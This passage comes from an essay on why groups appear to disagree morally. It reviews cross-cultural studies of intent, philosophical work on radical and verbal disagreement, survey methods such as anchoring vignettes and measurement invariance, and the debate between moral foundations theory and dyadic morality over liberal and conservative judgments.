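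One explanation is that all these societies care about both intentions and outcomes but weigh them differently. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) favor this kind of explanation in *Mental states*, arguing that people everywhere can consider intentions but do so more or less depending on the drawbacks and benefits. For example, people who cannot easily choose whom they live and work with may gain less from working out a wrongdoer's motives. Kupfer and colleagues still call it an active question whether cultures differ in how much their moral judgments depend on a wrongdoer's state of mind.

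The explanation could also be factual. People in parts of the Pacific say that nobody can really know what is in another person's mind, a view anthropologists call "opacity of mind". Aiyana Willard, who studied it in Fiji, says in Medical Xpress' *An accident?* (2019) that if we can never be certain what someone intended, we should judge the action by its outcome. A juror who cared a great deal about intentions could still reason this way, ignoring a defendant's claim that it was an accident because she thought the court could not check it.

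In *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues compared 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians (Fijians of Indian descent) and 561 North Americans. Indo-Fijians live under the same government as Yasawans and also strongly emphasize family and community, but unlike Yasawans, they do not avoid talking about other people's thoughts. Participants rated stories that included accidents, where someone causes harm without meaning to, and failed attempts, where someone means harm but causes none. On a scale from −2 to +2, Indo-Fijians rated failed attempts 0.85 points worse than accidents, and North Americans rated them 0.50 points worse. Yasawans rated accidents 0.20 points worse than failed attempts, though the uncertainty range was 0.01 to 0.38.

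The researchers tried to give everyone the same beliefs about each story by stating what the person in it knew or wanted. They then asked whether the person had acted on purpose or by accident. Yasawans rated the accidents more than a point less accidental than the other groups did, on average placing them midway between deliberate and accidental. They may therefore have judged accidents harshly partly because they doubted that these were accidents. McNamara and colleagues mention that Yasawans may suspect hidden intentions behind a mishap, and that some believe in sorcery that causes illness and death.

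This doubt cannot fully explain the Yasawans' judgments, because they also rated the accidents as less intentional than the failed attempts. If they had cared only about intention, they would have judged the failed attempts more harshly than the accidents, but they judged them slightly less harshly. They apparently gave more weight to outcomes than the other groups did. They still gave some weight to intention, since they rated deliberate harm 0.29 points worse than accidental harm.

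In a further study, McNamara and colleagues asked 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students to think about either thoughts or actions before judging the stories. Yasawans who had thought about thoughts rated failed attempts more harshly than accidents. This suggests that Yasawans usually pay less attention to intentions, and that a reminder is enough to change their verdicts. However, as part of the reminder, participants were asked which thoughts God would not want people to have and whether he might punish people for them. These questions may have persuaded participants that bad intentions matter morally, as well as drawing attention to intentions.

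In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) later argued that no known society disregards intentions in general. They suggest that when the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea say other people's minds are opaque, they are warning that people may lie about their motives. Someone who gives that warning cares what others intend. Groups may also disagree about how careful a person ought to be. People who depend on scarce water may think putting anything in a shared well is so dangerous that an honest mistake is no excuse. That judgment combines a belief about danger with a view about how much care people owe each other.

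Barrett and Saxe also describe people in Madagascar who believe that incest causes failed crops, accidents and the deaths of children, whether or not the couple knew they were related. They say the couple's intentions are irrelevant. But they distinguish clearly between accidentally and deliberately breaking a neighbor's bucket or killing his chicken. A researcher who asked them only about incest might conclude that they don't care about intentions, when their answers mostly reflect a belief about what incest does.

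Participants in the ten societies may also have interpreted the questions differently. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, suspected that Yasawans pointed to the middle of the scale because they thought this was the proper way to answer. Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might account for "some, much, or all" of the variation. Sperber's suggestion is less likely to be the full explanation, because Yasawans in the larger Fijian study gave different ratings to deliberate harms, accidents and harmless acts.

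### Radical disagreement

Many philosophers ask whether disagreements like these would last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement, which Folke Tersman revised in March 2026, calls a disagreement *radical* if it would persist in ideal circumstances, where nobody suffers from ignorance, bias or poor reasoning.

A disagreement over values need not be radical. Landlords may give more weight to property rights than tenants do because this suits them, and might change their minds if they could set their own interests aside.

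Moral realists question whether there are good grounds for believing that radical moral disagreements exist. They attribute disagreement to factual ignorance, self-interest, prejudice, a lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection. Derek Parfit added that people have pursued secular moral reasoning for a relatively short time, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement. Realists conclude that present disagreement does not rule out moral truths.

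Their critics infer that if well-informed, careful people would still disagree, then either there are no objective moral truths or people have no reliable way of finding them. Smyth sees the difficulty as mainly about reliability. A realist who thinks that whole societies inquired sincerely and were still badly wrong about morality has to explain why her own moral beliefs are more trustworthy. Relativists usually draw another conclusion from disagreements that reason cannot resolve. They hold that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a group's traditions, convictions or practices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) explains. A Southerner and a Northerner could then both be right about violence, each by the standards of his own region.

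Doris and his colleagues called the honor research a "potent counterexample" to the idea that moral disagreement would not be widespread under ideal conditions. Fitzpatrick replies that the people in these studies were far from such conditions. He relies on a theory, which Stich himself helped develop, that children absorb the norms of their group without noticing and as adults react to violations quickly and emotionally, often without being able to say why.

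Many realists think that people discover moral truths by a slower method called reflective equilibrium. People compare their judgments about particular cases with general principles and with everything else they believe, then revise whichever fits worst until their beliefs are coherent. Fitzpatrick argues that the participants' answers were the starting point for this method, not its result, so the answers don't show whether Southerners and Northerners would still disagree after reflecting properly.

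His reply is compatible with the disagreement having an evaluative source. If a Southerner has absorbed a norm of honor from the people around him, he values honor, however little he has thought about it. The reply also makes the realist's prediction difficult to test, because researchers would need to find people who have reflected enough. Leiter points to philosophers, who have had more practice than most people and still disagree about what makes actions right. But a realist could say that even philosophers have not finished reflecting, and Tersman points out that the available descriptions of the method are too vague to tell whether anyone has applied it competently.

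Tersman thinks it may be too early to estimate confidently how much moral disagreement is radical. Researchers would first need a settled list of the shortcomings that ideal conditions remove, and philosophers disagree about what belongs on it. For example, many think emotion distorts judgment, while others think it can help people judge well. If a Southerner's anger at an insult convinces him that it deserves a blow, he would be making a mistake on the first view but might be noticing something important on the second.

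## When are groups answering different questions?

Groups can give different answers to a survey question without disagreeing if they picture different acts, such as a beating and a tap on the palm. This can also happen when they picture the same act but interpret the question's wording or the answer scale differently.

### The act people imagine

Karl Duncker, whose doubts about comparing cultures Moody-Adams later revived, published a critique of ethical relativism in 1939. He accepted that societies judge practices differently, but asked whether they are judging the same thing. Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* describes Duncker's example of lending money at interest, which was a sin in biblical times and is routine today. Early borrowers were mostly people in desperate need, so a lender who charged them interest was profiting from their misery. Under capitalism, a borrower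 typically uses the loan to produce something at a profit, so it seems fair for the lender to take a share. Duncker concluded that there were "two different meanings of money-lending", each with its own valuation, and that people had not changed their valuation of usury.

He proposed that, in general, people who understand an act in the same way will also value it in the same way. Solomon Asch developed the idea in 1952, arguing that relativists and absolutists both wrongly assume that an act keeps its meaning when it moves from one society to another. Absolutists think that certain acts are right or wrong whatever the circumstances, while relativists point out that the unconditional verdicts of different societies contradict each other. Asch thought that relativists needed to show that people can attach opposed values to an identical situation, which a list of conflicting customs does not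 do.

Duncker's "meaning" covers more than a person's reading of a question. Suppose a medieval priest and a modern banker both hear the question "Is it wrong to charge interest?" If the priest thinks of a loan to a starving widow and the banker thinks of a loan to a factory, the source of their disagreement is interpretive. If they both think of the same loan to the same farmer, but the priest expects it to ruin him and the banker expects it to pay for a better plow, the source is factual. Ragsdale also applies Duncker's argument to the dispute over whether a fetus is fully human, but both sides may be thinking of the same operation on the same fetus, so their readings need not differ.

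This hardly matters for Duncker's purposes, since the priest and the banker could share all their values in either case. It matters to a survey researcher, who could remove the first disagreement, but not the second, by saying in the question who the borrower is.

The main objection to Duncker's argument is that it can explain away any disagreement. Suppose a Southerner and a Northerner disagree about a man who hit someone for insulting him. A follower of Duncker can say that one of them sees the blow as defending a reputation and the other sees it as losing one's temper. If they come to agree on what the blow means but still judge it differently, the follower can look for another difference in meaning. He will always find one, because no two people understand an act in exactly the same way. If he treats the different verdicts as proof that the meanings differ, no evidence could count against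 him.

Some differences in meaning are also differences in value. A Southerner who sees an insult as something a man has to answer already values honor, so it would be misleading to say that he and a Northerner differ only in how they understand the insult.

To avoid arguing in a circle, researchers have to find out what an act or a word means to people separately from how those people judge it. Ragsdale tried this with the Rokeach Value Survey, in which people rank a list of values by importance. Milton Rokeach, who designed the survey, had assumed that each value meant the same to everyone. When Ragsdale asked participants to interpret the values they had ranked, their interpretations tended to vary with the ranks they had given. For example, one person who ranked equality first understood it very differently from another who ranked it last.

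This is a good reason not to take the rankings at face value, but it does not show that the interpretations caused the rankings. Someone's dislike of equality may lead him to describe it as forcing everyone to live the same way. In that case, giving him a more attractive definition might not change his mind.

Ragsdale's *Relational Determination in Interpersonal and Intrapsychic Experience* (2021) suggests that moral differences that seem irreconcilable may be resolved once people take each other's context into account. When groups may be reading a question differently, researchers can partly test this by describing the act in more detail. Suppose that 74% of Group B and 34% of Group A answer "not wrong" when the question mentions only caning, but 60% and 50% do when it describes a single light stroke under written rules. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 10, which suggests that many people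 in the two groups had been picturing different things. However, the gap might also have shrunk if everyone had pictured the same moderately painful caning, because people with different values may disagree less about a light stroke than about a hard one. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask people what they had pictured.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* responds to Moody-Adams's objection to Brandt by arguing that careful observation and interviews can justify confidence that two cultures really value something differently. This seems right for an act as simple as hitting a man who is asleep. It is harder to be confident about marriage or debt, because people in another society may have in mind obligations that the interviewer never thought to ask about.

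### The words in the question

People may have the same practice in mind and still be answering different questions about it. For example, a man whose neighbors practice polygamy might accept it while a woman in another country rejects it, each tacitly adding "in our society". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their societies might share a more basic principle and apply it to different conditions. Both might think that marriage customs should leave nobody destitute, but only one has lost many of its young men in a war.

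In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie acknowledged this possibility but did not think it explained much. He thought people often condemn something because they react to it immediately, not because they have applied a general principle to local conditions. The woman may simply find polygamy repugnant, while the man does not.

Researchers can test whether each person means "in our society" without saying it by asking both people about both societies. If the woman says that polygamy is acceptable where the man lives, her disagreement with him disappears. If she says it is wrong there too, she was not speaking only about her own country.

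The same word can also express different concepts. One respondent may say people in her country have freedom because the police leave them alone, while another denies it because he is too poor to leave his village. "Justifiable", which the World Values Survey uses in its moral questions, could mean "right" or only "excusable in some circumstances". Someone who thinks abortion is always bad but sometimes forgivable might choose a high or a low number, depending on which meaning she has in mind. Rewording a question can therefore change people's answers, and it can also change the answers of language models.

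Some relativists think that moral words vary in this way all the time. In the simplest version, "wrong" means "I disapprove of it". If Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric says that it isn't, each is reporting an attitude, and both reports can be true. G. E. Moore objected that Jane and Eric would then not be disagreeing, although they obviously are. Finlay (2017) describes how some philosophers have since responded with evidence that people in many ordinary moral disagreements do not make incompatible claims. They conclude that a theory that says people always do must be mistaken.

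In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers (2011) proposes a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The parties stop using the word and look for something they still disagree about. Two astronomers arguing over whether Pluto is a planet can talk about its size and orbit instead. If they agree about those, and about everything else they can think of, their dispute was verbal. Two people arguing over whether Oswald killed Kennedy could agree on a definition of "killed" and still disagree about who fired the shots.

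Researchers could apply this to caning by avoiding the word "wrong" and asking instead whether the school should discipline the teacher, whether the law should allow caning, and whether parents would send their own children to a school that used it. If Groups A and B gave similar answers to all of these questions, they probably differed at first because they used "wrong" differently. If their answers differed, they would have a disagreement that does not depend on that word, but it might not be the original one. For example, a mother who thinks caning is terrible could oppose disciplining the teacher because the village would never find another one.

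The test also becomes harder to apply as the words become more basic. People can replace "wrong" with "ought not to be done", and then with "should not be done", but they may soon run out of other words for what they mean, a problem Chalmers recognizes. If two people's dispute continues at that point, the test can't show whether they really disagree or are using "should" in different ways.

A dispute about a word may still be worth having. Chalmers thinks that words often don't matter, but he allows that what a word ought to cover is sometimes a serious practical question. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) claim that people argue about how to use words all the time, often without realizing it, and call this "metalinguistic negotiation". In one of their examples, two cooks, Oscar and Callie, have tasted the same chili and agree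 about how hot it is, but Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says it isn't. In a kitchen, calling a dish spicy is a reason to stop adding spice, so their argument about the word is partly about what to do with the chili.

People who disagree about whether waterboarding is torture may be using different definitions of the word. In an example from Plunkett and Sundell, one speaker follows the United Nations and counts any act that inflicts severe physical or mental suffering to punish someone or obtain information. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which counted only pain rising to the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. Each speaker may be saying something true in his own sense of the word, but they still disagree about which definition to use. Because laws and moral rules forbid torture, that choice affects what interrogators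 may do to prisoners.

Chalmers's test would probably reveal this disagreement. If the two speakers stopped using the word "torture" and asked whether interrogators may waterboard a prisoner, they would presumably still give opposite answers. A researcher who found only that they defined the word differently would be wrong to conclude that they had no moral disagreement.

Plunkett and Sundell argue that people can disagree about what is good without meaning the same thing by "good". They were responding to a common inference in moral philosophy, from disagreement to shared meaning. R. M. Hare, for example, imagined a missionary who calls meek people good, on an island where the inhabitants use the same word for bold warriors. Hare concluded that the missionary and the islanders must mean the same thing by "good", because they obviously disagree. Plunkett and Sundell reply that the two sides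 could mean different things and still disagree about which meaning ought to guide people's lives.

Survey respondents usually answer alone and never hear each other's answers, so they are not negotiating with anyone. However, Plunkett and Sundell think people can hold incompatible views about a word before they meet. They discuss a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons about two planets whose inhabitants apply moral words to different things. On one planet, "morally right" might mean roughly "producing the most overall benefit", and on the other "in accordance with Kant's categorical imperative". The inhabitants of the two planets already disagree about which concept should govern how they live, even if they don't know about each other.

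An interpretive source can therefore accompany an evaluative one. A father in Group B may refuse to call caning "wrong" because he reserves that word for acts that deserve blame, and he may use it that way because he does not want people to blame teachers. Plunkett and Sundell admit that their account looks hardest to apply to the most basic terms, such as "good" and "right", and other philosophers still argue that people in a moral dispute share one meaning. The safer conclusion for survey research is that different answers, or even a strong impression of disagreement, do not show that respondents understood the words in the same way.

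### The answer scale

Two people may also agree about an act but choose different points on the scale. The economist Amartya Sen noticed an example of this in health surveys. Kerala has the longest life expectancy of any Indian state, yet its people report the most illness. People in Bihar, where life expectancy is low and medical care is poor, report the least. Americans report even higher rates of the same illnesses than people in Kerala, so anyone who relied on these reports would think that Bihar was healthier than the United States. *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) cites a comparison of self-rated health in 46 countries that put Indonesia, Nepal and Peru among the five healthiest, and Spain and France among the bottom five.

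Survey researchers call this problem *differential item functioning*. The term comes from educational testing, where it means that equally able students are not equally likely to answer a question correctly. In an opinion survey, it means that people with the same underlying view give different answers because they use the question or its scale differently. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, illustrate it with age. If a survey asked people whether they were young, middle-aged or elderly, a 45-year-old in a country where few people live long might answer "elderly", while a 45-year-old in the United States might answer "middle-aged", because they put the boundary between the categories in different places.

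King and colleagues developed a way to find these boundaries and correct for them. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several invented people described in short stories called *anchoring vignettes*. In one set of vignettes, about how much say people have in government, all five characters lack clean drinking water. Alison has the most say because she and her neighbors support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and is likely to win. Jane's opposition party has made the same promise but is certain to lose. Moses, who has the least say, cannot vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

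The possible answers are "no say at all", "little say", "some say", "a lot of say" and "unlimited say". Suppose one respondent gives herself "some say" and Jane "a lot of say", while another gives herself "little say" and Jane "no say at all". The second respondent has more say than the first, even though she rates herself lower, because Jane's situation is the same in both interviews and only the second respondent places herself above Jane.

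The simplest correction replaces each person's answer with her position among the vignettes. With one vignette, she can be below it, level with it or above it. Each further vignette adds two positions, so *J* vignettes give 2*J* + 1 positions, or eleven for the set of five. King and colleagues also built a statistical model that estimates where different kinds of people put the boundaries between categories. The model saves money because researchers can give the vignettes to only some of the respondents.

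In 2002, researchers asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones to rate how much say they had in government, and to rate the say of characters in short vignettes. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in an election that observers declared free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did. After adjusting for age, sex and education, the conventional analysis put China 0.67 standard deviations above Mexico, while the analysis using the vignettes put it 0.36 standard deviations below. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say lower than that of Moses, one of the vignette characters. The Chinese respondents had given themselves higher ratings than the Mexicans because they needed less influence to call it "some" or "a lot of" say.

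King and colleagues had no independent measure of how much say people had in government, so they judged the correction by what they knew about the two governments. They had a better check in a study of eyesight, where some respondents also read an eye chart. People in China and Slovakia reported nearly the same difficulty in recognizing someone across a road. After correction, the Chinese respondents' eyesight was 0.46 standard deviations worse. The Chinese respondents also did worse on the chart. On average, they could see at 6 meters what a person with normal sight sees at 10.8 meters, compared with 8.0 meters for the Slovakians.

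The method depends on two assumptions. The first, *response consistency*, is that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the characters. It would fail if people called an amount of influence "a lot" for Jane but not for themselves. Grol-Prokopczyk describes a probable failure in Wisconsin, where older adults rated the health of invented characters more harshly than younger adults did, apparently because they ignored an instruction to think of the characters as their own age. Using these ratings to correct people's reports of their own health gave the implausible result that health did not decline with age.

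The second assumption, *vignette equivalence*, is that everyone understands each character's situation in the same way, apart from random errors. Grol-Prokopczyk notes that an obese character might seem healthy in a poor country, where his weight shows he has enough to eat, but unhealthy in a rich one. King and colleagues found a similar problem when they considered asking about people who could run 20 kilometers. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running so far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and therefore less healthy than someone who could run only five.

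Anchoring vignettes therefore correct for differences in how people use answer categories, but they assume that everyone understands the question the same way, as King and colleagues openly state. If people in one country thought that "say in government" meant having a cousin in the ministry, while people in another thought of elections, the correction would fail. Researchers usually test for such differences by checking that respondents put the vignettes in the same order. This catches some misunderstandings but not all. Suppose people in Group B imagine every caning as gentler than people in Group A do. Both groups will still rank one stroke below ten, so the test will miss this difference.

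Correcting moral verdicts in this way is harder still. Moses lacks influence whatever respondents think of it, but to correct ratings of how wrong caning is, researchers would need other acts that everyone considers equally wrong, and groups with different values may not have any. Suppose both groups rate caning at 3 on a five-point scale of wrongness, but Group A rates queue-jumping at 2 and Group B rates it at 4. If researchers assume that both groups mind queue-jumping equally, they will conclude that Group B rates everything more severely and objects to caning less than Group A does. But Group B might use the scale exactly as Group A does and simply care more about order, in which case the correction would create a false difference in their views of caning. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) developed better methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes, but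 these could not show by themselves which acts two groups find equally wrong.

Comparing several verdicts by the same people avoids some of this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser asked people about harm caused by acting and the same harm caused by failing to act. Rural Mayans in the Mexican state of Chiapas judged the two alike, while Mayans in a nearby urban area and Western internet users judged the actions substantially worse. A habit of giving severe ratings should raise the ratings of actions and omissions together, so it would not explain this difference unless both ratings reached the top of the scale, leaving no room to distinguish them.

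### Moral questions in the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries how justifiable they find abortion, homosexuality and divorce, among other things, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). Researchers often combine several answers into one score. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used the abortion question in a scale from traditional to secular values, and the homosexuality question in another from survival to self-expression. Christian Welzel's index of "emancipative values" combines the abortion, homosexuality and divorce questions with others on equality and independence.

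To see whether such a score is comparable across countries, researchers test for *measurement invariance*. They assume that an underlying attitude, such as tolerance of other people's private choices, influences all the answers. First they check whether the answers are related to this attitude in the same way in every country. Then they check whether equally tolerant people give the same average answer to each question in every country. If equally tolerant people rate abortion two points lower in Poland than in Sweden, a lower Polish average for abortion does not show that Poles are less tolerant in general.

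Scales containing these moral questions have done badly in such tests. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, concluded that the value scales were not comparable across countries. Sokolov (2018) also found serious problems with Welzel's index. Many methodologists think it is unsafe to rank countries by a scale that fails, because people in different countries may understand its questions differently.

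In *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021), Welzel, Inglehart and two colleagues replied that a scale can fail for a reason that has nothing to do with understanding. In some countries nearly everyone chooses the lowest answer, which leaves little variation for a statistical test to work with. The effect is easy to calculate if each person either accepts or rejects a practice. When a share *p* of people accept one practice and a larger share *q* accept another, the highest possible correlation between the two answers is

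$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}$$

If 2% of a country's people accept abortion and 10% accept homosexuality, the correlation between the two answers cannot exceed 0.43, even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts homosexuality. In a country where 40% accept abortion and 50% accept homosexuality, it can reach 0.82. The answers would appear less closely related in the first country, even if people in both countries understood the questions perfectly. Welzel and his colleagues also argued that their index, despite failing the test, still predicted other differences between countries in the way they expected from their theory.

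Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) defended the tests in *Why Measurement Invariance Is Important in Comparative Research*. They pointed out that statistical methods designed for ordered answer categories can detect a strong relationship even when most people choose the same extreme answer. They also argued that making successful predictions does not make a scale comparable across groups. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high in every hot country would still predict where people buy ice cream, but it would overstate the temperature difference between hot and cold countries.

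Welzel and his colleagues are right that a failed test does not prove that people understood the questions differently, since different factual beliefs could also explain the failure. If more Poles than Swedes believe that life starts at conception, Poles might rate abortion lower than equally tolerant Swedes do, even though both understood the question the same way. But the critics are right that the overall score would then be a poor guide to how tolerant the two countries are.

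A successful test also doesn't prove that people understood the questions in the same way. Suppose everyone in one country took "justifiable" to mean "allowed by law", and its laws were strict about abortion, homosexuality and divorce. Answers to all three questions would be lower by a similar amount, and the test could treat this as lower tolerance. Researchers would miss the difference in meaning unless they asked people there what they thought the word meant.

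## Do American liberals and conservatives differ in values or in beliefs about harm?

American conservatives tend to condemn burning the national flag more severely than liberals do, and detaining illegal immigrants at the border less severely. Psychologists mostly accept that such gaps exist but disagree about their source. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other supporters of *moral foundations theory* think the two sides base their moral judgments on different sets of concerns, which would make the source evaluative. Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and other supporters of the *theory of dyadic morality* think both sides condemn whatever they see as harmful, but see different victims. That seems to make the source factual, though it depends on what people mean when they call someone a victim.

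### Five moral foundations

According to moral foundations theory, people are born prepared to care about several things, which each culture then develops in its own way. The original five foundations are care for those who suffer harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, proposed that liberals value virtues based on the first two, while conservatives value virtues based on all five. Fairness would then make up half of a liberal's morality but only a fifth of a conservative's. They added that liberals do not recognize many conservative concerns as moral, which suggests that liberals lack some values altogether.

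Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, tested this in four studies. Liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, and conservatives endorsed all five more equally. This result is weaker than the original proposal, since liberals could hold all five values and give three of them less weight.

Researchers usually measure the foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In one part, people rate how relevant various considerations, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, are to deciding what is right or wrong. In the other, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) had people answer as they thought a typical liberal or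 conservative would. Participants were right about the direction of the differences between the two groups but exaggerated their size.

The statement about authority does not say whose authority children should respect. If people assume it means conservative authorities, liberals might reject it only because they dislike those authorities. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* reports two studies that specified the politics of the people in the items. Conservatives endorsed loyalty, authority and purity more than liberals did even when the items were about moderates. Answers to this version did not differ significantly from answers to the original, so respondents had apparently not been reading the original items as about one political side. In the second study, however, conservatives endorsed care more than liberals did when the items were about conservatives,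 which suggests that how much people care about suffering depends partly on who is suffering.

The questionnaire also does not record the reasons for people's answers. A mother may think that all children need to learn respect for authority because she has seen teenagers get hurt when they run from the police. Her answer would raise her score for authority even though it comes from a belief about harm.

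### One concern and different victims

Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that most conservative concerns work like this mother's. They define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient (the one acted upon). People compare an act with this pattern, and the better it fits, the more immoral it seems. Readers condemn a man who "intentionally gished the little girl, who cried", although "gish" is not a word. Under the theory, an act must also break a norm and provoke a bad feeling to seem immoral. Someone who spits in his own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but few people would call him immoral because he has no victim.

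On this theory, loyalty and purity are names for types of values, and people hold these values because they expect harm when someone violates them. Schein and Gray's example is Anita Bryant, who campaigned against gay rights in the 1970s. She thought gay rights would persuade children to become gay, which would destroy their souls and the American family, bankrupt the nation and eventually lead to anarchy.

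In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a 2015 post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Schein and Gray compare the torment of being unable to marry the person you love with that of burning forever in a pit of fire. A conservative who opposes gay marriage because she believes it leads to eternal burning may care about suffering just as much as a liberal does. Their disagreement would then be factual, like a disagreement with the parents in Wainryb's later studies who beat children to drive out evil spirits.

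Schein and Gray test their explanation by asking people how harmful an act seems as well as how wrong it is. In one of Gray's studies, ratings of harm and impurity correlated at 0.87, so high that people may not have been rating two different things. Another study found statistically significant differences between liberals and conservatives in only 12% of its analyses. The post also suggests that conservatives look more concerned about purity because researchers ask about sex and religion. Liberals might look more concerned if researchers asked about organic food.

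In a reply for SPSP, Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto objected that the study behind the 12% figure could easily have missed real differences. Its samples ranged from 79 to 111 people, and it compared liberals with everyone else, so moderates, many libertarians and people with no interest in politics counted as conservatives. Suppose conservatives differ from liberals by 0.6 standard deviations on some measure, and moderates differ from liberals by 0.2 in the same direction. A group with equal numbers of conservatives and moderates would then differ from liberals by only 0.4, which a study with 50 people on each side would fail to detect about half the time.

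Haidt, Graham and Ditto agreed that people in Western cultures judge acts by their harmfulness more often than by anything else. But they thought Gray and his colleagues had stretched "harm" to cover any personal, institutional or spiritual offense. They also thought Gray and his colleagues had shown only that harm was the most important moral concern, not that all morality is about harm, as they had claimed. Finally, they pointed out that the theory doesn't explain why liberals and conservatives see harm in different things.

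### Acts written to be harmless

Researchers have tried to test the theories against each other with stories about acts that seem wrong but hurt nobody. In Haidt's best-known story, a brother and sister on vacation sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many people immediately say this was wrong and mention the risk of a disabled child. When the interviewer reminds them of the contraception, they look for another reason, and some eventually say they can't explain why it is wrong but just know it is. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and concluded that people often condemn an act by intuition and mention harm only afterwards, to justify themselves.

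If he is right, harm cannot be the basis of all moral judgment. Schein and Gray reply that the researchers, not the participants, decided that these acts were harmless. They cite a 2015 study by Edward Royzman and colleagues as evidence that participants see substantial harm in them. A reader may doubt that the siblings will feel closer in ten years, whatever the story stipulates. Schein and Gray also object that the stories are bizarre. Others involve eating a dog or having sex with a corpse, and people may be reacting partly to how strange these acts are. According to the SPSP post, the difference in how people process harm and impurity disappears when researchers use more ordinary examples.

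People who cannot name a victim may still have a vague sense that there is one, so Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward measured quick, intuitive reactions. Both liberals and conservatives saw harm in supposedly harmless acts such as masturbation. Even so, Haidt could say that people saw harm in these acts because they had already condemned them.

Schein and Gray's own theory allows for this. They hold that perceiving harm makes an act seem wrong and that judging an act wrong makes it seem harmful. They call the second process *dyadic completion*, and Haidt, Graham and Ditto accept that it happens. Both theories therefore predict that people who condemn an act will tend to see a victim, so even a strong correlation between ratings of harm and wrongness can't show which came first.

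Conclusions about the sources of moral disagreement can depend on how the data are analyzed, as a dispute about genetically modified food shows. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin found that many American opponents of this food wanted to ban it no matter how small the risks or how great the benefits. They called these opponents absolutists and linked their opposition to disgust. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalyzed the data and found that perceived harm predicted moral judgments more directly than disgust did. They also found that the absolutists' judgments were somewhat more sensitive to consequences than those of other opponents.

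Inbar and colleagues (2016) replied that Gray and Schein had wrongly treated all opposition as moral. When they instead compared absolutists with the other opponents, disgust had 2.7 times as much weight as perceived risk in predicting who was an absolutist. These results are compatible, because perceived harm may explain how strongly people condemn the food, while disgust may do more to explain why some say that no evidence would change their minds. But they may be wrong about themselves, because they may never have seriously imagined the food being safe.

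### Twelve studies of vulnerability

In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), including Gray, propose that the two sides see harm in different places because they have different "assumptions of vulnerability", meaning beliefs about who or what is especially vulnerable to "victimization, harm, and mistreatment". The article's twelve studies had more than 6,000 participants in total, according to the University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026).

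Most of the studies concern four clusters of targets. These are the Environment, the Othered (such as immigrants and transgender people), the Powerful (such as police officers and CEOs) and the Divine (such as the Bible). Three of the twelve were preliminary. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, describes the other nine:

| Participants | What they did | Main result |
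|---|---|---|
| 400 | Judged six political scenarios and rated how vulnerable the targets were | Vulnerability ratings predicted verdicts better than political orientation did |
| 932 | Rated three targets in each cluster and judged acts that victimized them | Liberals gave higher ratings to the Environment and the Othered, conservatives to the Powerful and the Divine |
| 1,832 religious Americans | Rated the same clusters | The same pattern, with higher ratings for the Divine overall |
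| 920 | Rated the clusters twice, a week apart | Ratings hardly changed |
| 484 | Gave their views on eight political issues and completed measures of vulnerability and moral foundations | Vulnerability ratings explained some differences that moral foundations did not |
| 403 | Rated definitions of the clusters, without examples | The same political pattern |
| 278 | Guessed whether ambiguous symbols stood for something vulnerable, after seeing words from the clusters | Guesses closely matched the ratings people gave openly |
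| 186 | Chose which of two charities would receive real money | People favored charities for targets they had rated as vulnerable |
| 506 | Wrote about one character's vulnerability, or only read the story | Writing about a rich character made his refusal to give money seem less wrong |

The study with 484 participants compares the two theories most directly. Its issues included transgender rights and health insurance regulation. For issues involving the environment and marginalized groups, vulnerability ratings predicted people's positions much better than moral foundations did. Womick and colleagues report that, across their studies, assumptions of vulnerability "usually" explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations did.

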